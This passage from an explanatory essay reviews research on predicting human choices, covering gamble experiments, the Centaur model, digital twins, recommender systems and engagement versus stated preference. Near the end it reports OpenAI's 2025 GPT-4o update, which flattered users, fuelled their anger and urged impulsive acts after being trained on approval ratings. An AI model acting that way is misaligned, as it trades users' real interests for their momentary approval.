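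In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues used only self-play to train a program for a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. It played better than top humans in a two-player variant, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In the full seven-player game, it did poorly when all the other players were programs that had learned from human games, because it had learned conventions they didn't share.

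Researchers then combined search with human data, using the approach that Jacob and colleagues had also applied to chess. The program starts with a model of how likely a person is to choose each action, and raises the probability of actions that the search rates highly:

P(action) ∝ P(a person would choose it) × exp(value of the action / λ)

The number λ determines how closely the program sticks to human play. Suppose people in a certain position support their ally 80 percent of the time and attack 20 percent of the time, and the search scores attacking 1 unit higher. If λ is 1, the program attacks about 40 percent of the time. If λ is 0.1, it almost always attacks, and if λ is very large, it behaves just like the model of people.

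A program called Diplodocus learned the board game Diplomacy by self-play while staying close to human behaviour. In 2022, two versions of it entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, in which players could not talk to each other. Both versions had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. In the same year, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games in which the players could negotiate in writing. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once.

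Both programs searched, and both would probably have been weaker without search. The self-play program also searched, but it lacked a model of how people behave. The results measure success at the game rather than forecast accuracy, so they don't show how often Cicero correctly predicted that an ally was about to betray it.

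## Trained models and human choices in the laboratory

A chess model can be built on the assumption that the player wants to win, but someone choosing between gambles may want the highest average payoff, a sure thing or a small chance of a fortune. A predictor has to infer which from the choices themselves. Psychologists and economists have recorded millions of such choices in experiments. Models trained on these records can predict people's choices well without any information about the brain, but their accuracy depends on the training data and on how new the task is.

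### Thirteen thousand gambles

Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems that each offer two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem five times, for a total of at least 975,000 answers. The experiment with Zurich students had only 50 lotteries.

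A model has to forecast the share of answers that favour each gamble. Even a perfect model would miss some of these shares, because 15 people are a small sample. If 60 percent of all people would take a gamble, the share in a sample of 15 will typically be off by 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on how much each person's five answers vary.

Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on the problems and restricted what some of them could learn. One network had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any curve for the value of money. Another could also learn any curve for how people weigh probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted network could let the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered. The more restricted networks predicted choices better with little data, but the least restricted one predicted them best with the full dataset. People's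 choices therefore contain regular patterns that prospect theory misses.

The researchers then found a simpler model that did almost as well. It has two curves for money and two for probability, and the gambles on offer determine how much each curve counts. An alien that had never felt the appeal of a sure thing could have built the same model, but it would have needed answers from thousands of people.

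Ori Plonsky and colleagues (2025) relied more on theory in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. They started from a model called BEAST, which assumes that people combine a rough estimate of each gamble's average payoff with a few imagined outcomes. Some of these imagined outcomes are distorted, for example because people expect the worst. Their model, BEAST-GB, passes BEAST's forecast and descriptions of the gambles to a machine-learning program. The program builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

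BEAST-GB won a forecasting competition. On two large datasets, it also beat dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. It predicted choices in new experimental settings better than a forecast that reused the choice rates from another setting. This fits the earlier finding that economic theories carry over to new lotteries better than general-purpose machine learning does. But BEAST-GB builds on BEAST, a model created by people who had spent years studying other people, and an alien would have to develop something similar.

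### Expecting people to do the sums

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) includes a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 on average, so someone who maximises expected value would take it. But 80 percent of respondents chose the certain 3,000, although the money was imaginary.

Prospect theory predicts this correctly even with the parameters estimated from the Zurich students. They give an 80 percent chance a decision weight of about 0.51, so the gamble is worth about 2,035, well below 3,000.

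Language models tend to forecast as if people had done the first sum. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 of the choices13k problems. The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

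| Who or what chose or predicted | Correlation with the highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | |

The reported errors imply that most people chose the gamble with the lower average payoff in about 26 percent of problems. GPT-4o predicted that most people would do so in only about 3 percent of problems.

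The forecasts were also far too certain. In the Israeli example, a forecast that everyone will gamble is wrong by 80 percentage points, a squared error of 0.64, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 50 percent. When the five models reasoned step by step, GPT-4-Turbo had the lowest average error, at 0.16. A forecast of 50 percent for every problem would have had an average error of about 0.05, based on the correlations and errors in the study. With that baseline, all five models would have negative completeness.

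This is partly because the models gave a single yes-or-no answer to each problem, which counts as a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. But Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked for the share of people who would choose each gamble. The forecasts also correlated somewhat with people's choices, so rescaling the forecasts would make them much more useful.

Stopping the models from reasoning didn't make their forecasts reliably resemble human choices. When GPT-4-Turbo had to answer immediately, it seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems. Oddly, when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

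One possible cause is that models learn from books and articles whose editors have removed many of the mistakes. Another is that people also overestimate each other. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people underestimated how cautious others would be in some choices and how keen on risk they would be in different ones.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models an experiment in which people had inferred what someone wanted from 47 choices. For example, someone who takes one sweet and leaves two others behind probably likes that sweet a lot. People make such inferences much as if the chooser were rational. GPT-4o ranked the choices almost exactly as people had, with a correlation of 0.97. Language models may therefore have learned how people think others decide, which differs from how people actually decide.

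Newer models also tend to maximise expected value when they choose for themselves. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered models choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10 percent chance of $100. When a small version of Qwen3 reasoned before answering, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the guaranteed amount. It took probabilities nearly at face value and showed little sign of weighting losses more heavily than gains. In principle, it could still have predicted that people would choose differently.

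Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, where they found that making models larger didn't help them match people's aversion to risk. The bias probably persists, but its current size is unclear because neither study repeated Liu and colleagues' test on the strongest current models.

### Centaur

Language models predict people's choices much better when they are trained on choices people have made. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Their dataset, Psych-101, describes 160 psychology experiments in plain English and includes more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict those choices.

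In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly picks one of four options whose payoffs drift over time. The transcript gives the instructions, then each key the person pressed and the points they got. Centaur takes the transcript up to a given choice and assigns a probability to each key the person might press next. Because its input includes the person's earlier choices, it can pick up individual habits, much as Aaronson's program for guessing key presses did.

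Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64 percent (a geometric mean) to the choices of people whose data had been kept out of its training. The original Llama assigned those choices about 56 percent, and cognitive models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks assigned them about 57 percent.

Centaur also predicted people better than the original Llama did when the tasks changed. One test replaced the spaceships in a familiar experiment's story with magic carpets. Another added a third option to a two-option task, and a third test used logical reasoning problems, a kind of task missing from the training data.

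Binz, Akata and colleagues ran a larger test in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They assembled Psych-201, which contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside Centaur's training set, its forecasts were better than those of the model it was built on by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The gain is fairly small, but it suggests that Centaur learned something that carries over to other experiments. The team included Centaur's creators, so an independent test would be more convincing.

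### Predicting behaviour without modelling the mind

Centaur's creators presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, though an early version of their paper called it the first true unified model of human cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reply in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition".

They mainly argue that a theory of the mind has to describe mechanisms that rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows for people remembering an event better as time passes, or recalling long lists of words more easily than short ones. Centaur could learn either pattern if it were in the training data, and restrictiveness measures this kind of flexibility.

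Orr and colleagues add that Centaur has 70 billion parameters, or about 7,000 for each choice in the data. This comparison is less damaging than it sounds because Centaur's training left Llama's own parameters unchanged and adjusted a small number of added ones, according to Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. Testing the model on people and tasks it hasn't seen also guards against memorising.

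Another objection is that Centaur may not be doing the same task as people. In a go/no-go task, people have to press a key when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. Holding back is hard because they have to react quickly. Centaur reads a written account of the signals and key presses, with no time pressure. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given people the written version to see whether they respond to it in the same way.

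In a later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur has only ever done one task. It is given the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how the story continues. The 160 experiments are 160 stories, so success on all of them doesn't show that Centaur has the range of abilities people need to take part in the experiments.

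Other language models may come close to Centaur without its training. Da Pelo and colleagues studied the two-step task, in which a person's first choice affects which options come next. Models that had only looked up information about how the task works fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues say that inferring a human-like mind from human-like output is a mistake, like inferring that an aeroplane flies the way a bird does.

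The critics are right that Centaur's accuracy doesn't show how people think, but that matters less for prediction. An alien that could correctly finish stories about people would be an excellent predictor, however it did so, and Orr and colleagues accept that Centaur may be getting better at this. The lack of a mechanism matters for prediction only if it makes forecasts worse under new conditions.

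Readers could also easily mistake a forecast for an explanation. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it. Suppose a model predicts that the bookkeeper will take the $24 job and adds that she is worried about the rent. It may have learned the forecast from similar people and the reason from what people typically write about unemployment. Someone could test the reason by seeing whether she becomes choosier when her rent falls. Even her own account might not settle whether the reason is right, since Wang cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made.

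### A game with four buttons

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave Centaur a task it couldn't have seen before. The player has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then has to name the biased button.

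Each button starts with a 25 percent chance of being the biased one, or odds of 1 to 3. A red result multiplies a button's odds by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Three reds in a row from the same button raise its probability to 66 percent. A single green after that lowers it to 28 percent, almost back to the initial 25 percent.

A player who always made the best use of the evidence would be right about 68 percent of the time. The 46 people who finished the experiment were right about 61 percent of the time. Two versions of Centaur did little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, and no better than comparable Llama models without the extra training.

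This result differs from Centaur's success on new tasks because the two tests measure different things. In Psych-101 and Psych-201, Centaur continues a transcript of a real person's choices, so it can do well by predicting that someone who keeps pressing the same key will press it again. Here it had to play by itself, so it had no human choices to continue, and an early mistake would have become part of the input for its later choices.

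The prompt's wording may also have put Centaur at a disadvantage. Centaur's training transcripts mark each choice with pairs of angle brackets, but the prompt that Guiomar and colleagues print doesn't. A fair test of prediction would give Centaur the games that the 46 people played, written in its usual format, and have it predict which button each person pressed next.

Even so, the result counts against the claim that Centaur captures human cognition. If Centaur had learned how people weigh evidence in general, it should have played this game roughly as they do. Someone predicting how people would behave in an experiment that nobody has run also has no human choices to put in the transcript.

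### Longer reasoning

Guiomar and colleagues also compared eight language models with short and long reasoning. They split each player's errors into those caused by pressing uninformative buttons and those caused by drawing the wrong conclusion at the end. The table shows the loss from each kind of error in percentage points.

| Player | Lost by choosing buttons badly | Lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
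|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with long reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Long reasoning made the models much better at drawing conclusions, where it saved 10.9 points on average, and slightly better at choosing buttons, where it saved 3. It also made them more like people in some ways, such as being less likely to forget early results or stick with their first impression. But people and models still made mistakes in different places, so anyone who assumed that either plays like the other would be misled.

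In the gambles, reasoning made Tak and colleagues' models follow expected value more closely, which made their choices less like people's. The two results are compatible because longer reasoning generally brings a model closer to the correct answer, and in the button game people are already fairly close to it. When people reliably depart from the correct answer, as with the sure 3,000 pounds, a model that reaches it by careful reasoning needs to distinguish that answer from its prediction of what people will choose.

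### Why larger models improve and assistants get worse

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and the result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, gives helpful answers and, increasingly, reasons before answering.

Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201. In nearly every comparison, the base model was better at predicting what people had done. Predictions were worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small, but across successive generations of Qwen models, the gap between the base and instruction-trained versions grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16. Over the same generations, the base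 models got better at predicting people.

Ziems and colleagues found much the same improvement with scale. They tested 85 small base models of the same design, trained with different amounts of computation. On Psych-101, forecasts improved steadily with more computation, which accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the models' errors. Tests of 35 larger base models suggested that performance on most tasks would continue to improve.

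Scale and post-training can have opposite effects on how well a model predicts human choices, because a larger model learns more from its text, while post-training rewards a model for good answers. Suppose 60 percent of people would take a certain gamble. A small base model might put the figure at 50 percent and a larger one at 58 percent. If the gamble has the higher average payoff, the assistant made from the larger model might put 95 percent on it, which raises the error from 2 points to 35.

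Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models pick people's most common response less often than base models do. Overconfidence alone wouldn't cause this drop, so it isn't the whole problem. The drop was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. A base model may have learned people's usual mistakes from its training text, and training it to reason correctly would then remove them.

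Larger models don't match human behavior better in every respect either. Ziems and colleagues found that they were no better at matching people's aversion to risk or how people use what they learned from one task to guess the rewards in a related one. Among models of up to 8 billion parameters trained directly on these tasks, the larger ones weren't noticeably better than the smaller ones. The obstacle may be something other than a lack of computing power, though much larger models might do better.

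Post-training doesn't have to make forecasts worse, but the best assistant is unlikely to be the best starting point for predicting people. Centaur is a post-trained model, but its creators trained it on human choices instead of good answers. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from a base model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on 21.4 million human interactions, such as conversations and experiments. The resulting model came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 tests of imitating people, more than any single leading general-purpose model in the comparison. Many of those tests came with training data of the same kind, which the researchers used, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would do in new situations.

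### Predicting a particular person

All these models could predict the average person well and still be little help in predicting a particular person, such as the bookkeeper. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to model individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views, gave each transcript to a language model, and asked it to answer questions as that person would.

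On a long-running American social survey, the models matched people's answers about 69 percent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their original answers about 81 percent of the time. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report that the models were 85 percent as accurate as the people were at reproducing their own answers.

That comparison slightly overstates the models' performance, because a predictor can be right more often than a person is consistent. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, at random. They will give the same answer on two occasions 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time, but a predictor that always says "yes" will be right 90 percent of the time. If 90 percent were the highest possible score, the models' 69 percent would be about 77 percent of it.

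The interviews clearly helped predict survey answers, but they had no clear advantage over a short demographic description in predicting how people played economic games for money. Those games are closer to the bookkeeper's decision than opinion questions are.

Other researchers have built "digital twins", language models that are given a person's earlier answers and predict how that person would answer new questions. Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions for *Twin-2K-500* (2025). On held-out questions, the twins matched people's actual answers about 72 percent of the time. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers about 82 percent of the time.

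The twins did much worse in new experiments. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with people from the same panel and compared each person with their twin on 164 measures. The average correlation between a person and their twin was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. Adding detailed information about each person made the twins better at ranking people, but barely better at predicting their exact answers.

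A twin can have both an accuracy of 72 percent and a correlation of 0.2. If most people give the same answer to a question, the twin can predict most answers correctly without any information about how people differ. The correlation leaves out the answer people share and measures only how well the twin predicts who will answer differently.

Binz and colleagues found even less benefit from personal details. They gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any diagnoses and questionnaire answers, and then had the models predict that person's responses in Psych-201. The average change ranged from 0.02 standard deviations worse to 0.02 better. One reason may be that the models also had the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, which probably predict the next choice better than age does.

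Predicting people over many years is even harder. Ziems and colleagues gave models Americans' survey answers from waves starting in 1986 and asked them to predict the same people's answers in 2019. Accuracy rose more slowly with scale on this task than on most of the opinion and behaviour tasks.

### Predictors that learned from human text

The main objection to using any of these language models as evidence about aliens is that they were trained on human writing. Before Llama was fine-tuned on experiments to make Centaur, it had already learned from an enormous amount of text by people, much of it about what people want and why they do things. An alien newly arrived on Earth would have read none of it, so the models' success may overstate how well an outsider could predict human decisions.

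Some evidence suggests that the models' predictions draw on what people have written rather than on general principles of human behaviour. Ziems and colleagues found that forecasts of people's opinions improved fastest with scale for groups that feature heavily in English text on the web, and more slowly for others. If the models had worked out such principles, how much a group writes online should matter less. The models' tendency to overrate people's rationality also seems to be learned from human writing, since people make the same mistake about each other.

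The objection applies much less to the networks that Peterson and colleagues trained, which received the probabilities and payoffs of each gamble and the choices people made, but no text. They show that an outsider can learn to predict people from behaviour alone, at least when it has a great many examples and someone has already reduced the situation to a few numbers. The bookkeeper's decision doesn't come in that form, so an alien would first have to find out that her father's illness and the length of her commute matter.

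An alien could also learn from what people write, as the language models did. Llama has never lived a human life, but even before it was trained on Psych-101, it predicted people's choices about as well as the psychologists' specialised models. Some of that accuracy came from seeing each person's earlier choices in the transcript, and the rest presumably came from the text it had already been trained on. How much an alien could learn this way would depend on whether it could understand the text. A language model had the advantage of learning its concepts from human writing.

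## Systems that predict people in daily use

Recommender systems, the programs that pick which videos, posts and products people see online, have to predict what people do in daily life. People in an experiment, by contrast, know they are being studied and choose between a few options written by a researcher. Companies use a recommender system's predictions to decide what to show next, so the predictions can change the behaviour the system is predicting.

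### How a recommender predicts a click

Suppose a video site has to estimate whether the bookkeeper will click on a video about repairing old clocks. A common method gives every user and every video a short list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers until they fit the clicks on record. Say that hers are 2 and −1, and the video's are 1 and 0.5. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5. People ignore most videos, so the program subtracts a constant, say 3, and converts the resulting −1.5 into a probability:

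1 / (1 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.18

Her numbers depend on what she has clicked on before, and the video's numbers depend on who has clicked on it. Nobody has to decide what the numbers stand for. If people who watch the same sewing videos as she does tend to watch the clock video, the forecast goes up. The program has no information about whether she enjoys seeing broken things work again or whether her father mended clocks.

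Most feeds predict several actions at once. Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023) that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Twitter, now called X, published newer ranking code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's engineers had removed every hand-designed feature, leaving a neural network that works from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. With enough records, an alien could build a similar system without knowing what a joke or an argument is.

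### Three months of records from 200 people

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could make such predictions in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*. Their benchmark, OmniBehavior, uses the September to November 2025 records of 200 people on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. The records cover videos, live streams, adverts, shopping and searches, with thousands of actions per person on average. Kuaishou supplied the data, and some of its employees co-wrote the study.

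A model receives a short profile of the user, their past behaviour, and a description of, for example, a new video. It then predicts whether they will like or share the video and how long they will watch. In other tasks, it predicts what they will write to customer service. F1, the score for yes-or-no actions, penalises both false alarms and misses. If someone likes 10 videos out of 100, a program that never predicts a like is right 90 percent of the time but scores 0, while one that always predicts a like scores about 18 out of 100.

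| Predictor | Actions on videos | Watching time | Messages to customer service | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 50.2 | 68.8 | 74.6 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.1 | 64.2 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26.9 | 64.4 | 55.3 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.9 | 66.0 | 54.3 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.5 | 65.0 | 46.3 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.1 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.6 |

The overall score also includes live streams, adverts and purchases. All of these models now have successors, which may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the customer-service messages, including its own, although its grades mostly matched those of two other models in the team's next study.

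The annotators were three engineering graduates who had never met the users and worked from the same records as the models on a sample of the tasks. They beat the best model by about 17 points on video actions and on messages to customer service, but by only about 3 or 4 on watching time and adverts. Being human may help most in guessing what an annoyed customer will write, though the benchmark wasn't designed to test this. The benchmark also leaves out Kuaishou's own recommender, which has far more clicks to learn from, so the scores don't show how well the platform predicts people.

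A user's own history substantially improved Qwen3-235B's predictions. Chen and colleagues measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a case where the user acted than to one where they didn't. It did so 67 percent of the time with the user's own history, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, with no history or somebody else's. The user's age and gender and the video's topic were therefore almost no help on their own in predicting what that user would do. However, longer histories of the same user didn't consistently improve the models' forecasts.

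The models also erred in a consistent direction. Real users responded with a like, a purchase or some other positive action less than 10 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues report that models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40 to 60 percent. In customer-service conversations, real users were often blunt or angry, while the simulated ones were polite.

The models also made users harder to tell apart. In the real records, one person's behaviour at different times typically differed only 0.29 times as much as behaviour differed between people. For simulated users, the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87. The digital twins described earlier had a milder version of this fault, since their answers varied less than people's did. A company that tested a new feature on such users would probably overestimate how many people would like it and underestimate how many would leave.

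Chen and colleagues argue that predicting people well requires records from many activities over a long time. They traced 180 events, such as purchases, back through the logs, and found that over 60 percent relied on cues from more than three days earlier. One purchase followed 12 days of searches, videos and live streams about the brand Xiaomi. But a language model picked out these chains, and although people checked them, a search that comes before a purchase may not have caused it.

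### Switching on a model's reasoning

*OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, again with co-authors from Kuaishou, compared seven sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off. Turning reasoning on changed the average OmniBehavior score by between −0.3 and +1.2 points, with a gain of 0.6 for the largest version. Reasoning had made models' choices less like people's in the laboratory gambles, but here it made little difference. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found mostly generic justifications and guesses.

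They then trained small models to reason about the user in a fixed order. The model describes what sets this user apart, infers their recent interests, mood and tiredness, and checks whether the video suits them. Next, it judges whether the choice will be deliberate or impulsive, and gives a decision. A larger model wrote 16 examples of this reasoning for each case, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the right answer. This produced 9,881 training examples from 200 Kuaishou users who weren't in the benchmark.

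| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training, reasoning off | 30.8 |
| No extra training, reasoning on | 30.8 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 31.6 |
| Trained on free-form reasoning | 34.3 |
| Trained on structured reasoning | 41.4 |

Training on correct answers used the same examples as training on structured reasoning but produced less than a tenth of the gain, so the improvement can't come mainly from more exposure to Kuaishou's data. The step about the user's recent state seems to matter most for yes-or-no actions. When the researchers removed it from a smaller model's training, the score for those actions fell from 28.8 to 19.7, lower than the score with no fixed structure.

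More thinking therefore helped once the researchers had listed the steps to think through. They based those steps partly on psychological theories of how people act, which an alien would have to discover for itself. The trained model scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude had no training on Kuaishou users, and both did far worse than the human annotators. The test covered the same platform and the same three months as the training data, so the gain might shrink on other platforms or in other periods.

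The written reasoning may not match what users actually thought. For messages to customer service, the larger model received the real message and had to produce reasoning that led to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage explanations made up after the fact. Such explanations can still improve forecasts if they point the model to the right parts of the record.

### Watching more than you want to

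When a company treats what people watch as evidence of what they want, its forecast of their viewing becomes a partial value model. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. The host can misread the guest while meaning well, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company, too, only wants its users to be happy.

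In their model, the bookkeeper opens a video app and each video is worth v to her while she is still interested. It also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, she stays interested with probability q. Once her interest ends she would rather leave, but with probability p a video is tempting enough that she watches the next one on impulse. The impulse videos are worth nothing to her and still cost W each. On average, this gives:

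videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and compare two feeds. One holds her interest for longer, and the other is more tempting.

| Feed | q | p | Videos she wanted | Videos on impulse | Total watched | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

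A system that predicts viewing time well would forecast nine videos for each feed. If it also assumed that each video adds 1 to her satisfaction, it would be right about the interesting feed but predict nine times her actual satisfaction with the tempting one. Better forecasts of viewing time wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The viewing figures can also mislead the company about the future. If it makes the tempting feed even more tempting, raising p from 0.8 to 5/6, she watches 10 videos on average and her satisfaction falls to 0. If p rises any further, opening the app does her more harm than good on average. Her considered side anticipates this, so she stops using the app. Someone extending the upward trend would have predicted 11 videos, but viewing drops from 10 to none.

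Surveys can reveal differences in satisfaction that viewing time doesn't show. With the interesting feed, her satisfaction rises by 1 for every extra video in a session. With the tempting feed, it averages 1 however many videos she watches, because longer sessions contain more videos she didn't want as well as more she did. Even a fairly small survey could distinguish the two feeds. Platforms do run such surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well a video matched their interests. Meta's earlier rules for identifying people's true interests turned out to have a precision of only 48.3 percent, meaning that slightly more than half of the interests they identified were wrong.

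The model greatly simplifies people and treats the preferences of the user's considered side as what the user really wants. That assumption is reasonable, but it can't be derived from the viewing data, because behaviour alone can't identify a reward.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking program would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that the user followed. They then asked the users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

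Users rated the tweets chosen by the program only slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the program ranks their tweets. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Predicted engagement was a good guide to how people would spend their time, but it was hardly better than showing the newest tweets first at giving them what they said they wanted.

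Stated preferences have problems too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's survey answers, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from leaving out tweets from the other side. Some people may sincerely want that on reflection. Others may answer as the reader they would like to be, in which case a predictor that relied on those answers would forecast their clicks less accurately and might not please them either. A platform that ranked all its posts by stated preference might get different results, because the study used only about twenty tweets per person, and the ranking program had chosen half of them.

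### A chatbot that agreed too much

Chatbot developers use approval much as platforms use viewing time. In post-training, they reward a model for replies that score well. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, using an additional score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version did well in the company's standard tests and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release, and later said that launching it had been "the wrong call".

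The company thinks the ratings favoured agreeable replies and, along with other changes, weakened the main score that had limited flattery. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If the bookkeeper asks whether to turn down $24 an hour and hears that she obviously deserves better, she may well give a thumbs-up. Three months later, with no job and no savings, she may wish she had been asked how long her money would last. A system could therefore predict her approval correctly and still be a poor guide to the advice she would later want.

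The evidence for this reading is suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI was giving an early assessment of its own mistake, and it had made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Its account also does not follow individual users over time, so the people who complained may not be the ones who had approved. In that case, the trial failed because it involved the wrong users or asked the wrong questions, not necessarily because anyone changed their mind.

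### Forecasts that change what people do

A deployed system also affects its own evidence, because people can only click on what they see. Suppose someone would click on 10 percent of cooking videos and 10 percent of chess videos. By chance, she clicks on two of the first ten cooking videos and none of the first ten chess videos. A program that always shows whichever kind has the higher click rate will then show her only cooking. Her click rate for cooking will settle at about 10 percent, which is still higher than the zero recorded for chess, so the program never shows her chess again. It will predict her cooking clicks accurately, but she will wrongly appear from its records to dislike chess. Designers can reduce this problem by showing people some things at random.

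Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts that the ranking program has shown them, and that people who post may learn to write whatever it rewards. Even the newest-first tweets in their comparison were therefore partly a product of the program. OmniBehavior's records were also shaped by ranking, because they show how people responded to what Kuaishou chose to show them. In a working feed, a model's prediction would also influence what the user sees next, but the benchmark doesn't include this effect.

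How deeply these systems change people is less certain. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing how the platforms ranked posts had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents, over periods of up to three months. But that experiment couldn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and people began to write different posts as a result.

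We therefore can't separate how well a deployed system models people from how much it steers them just by observing it. An alien that kept its forecasts to itself wouldn't steer anyone, but if it learned from a platform's records, it would learn how people behave when that platform chooses what they see. Suppose a job site predicts that the bookkeeper will apply only for jobs near her home, and shows her only those. The forecast will come true whether she hates commuting or would have taken the $30 job across town. The site could find out which only by showing her some distant jobs.

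## What brain data adds to a prediction

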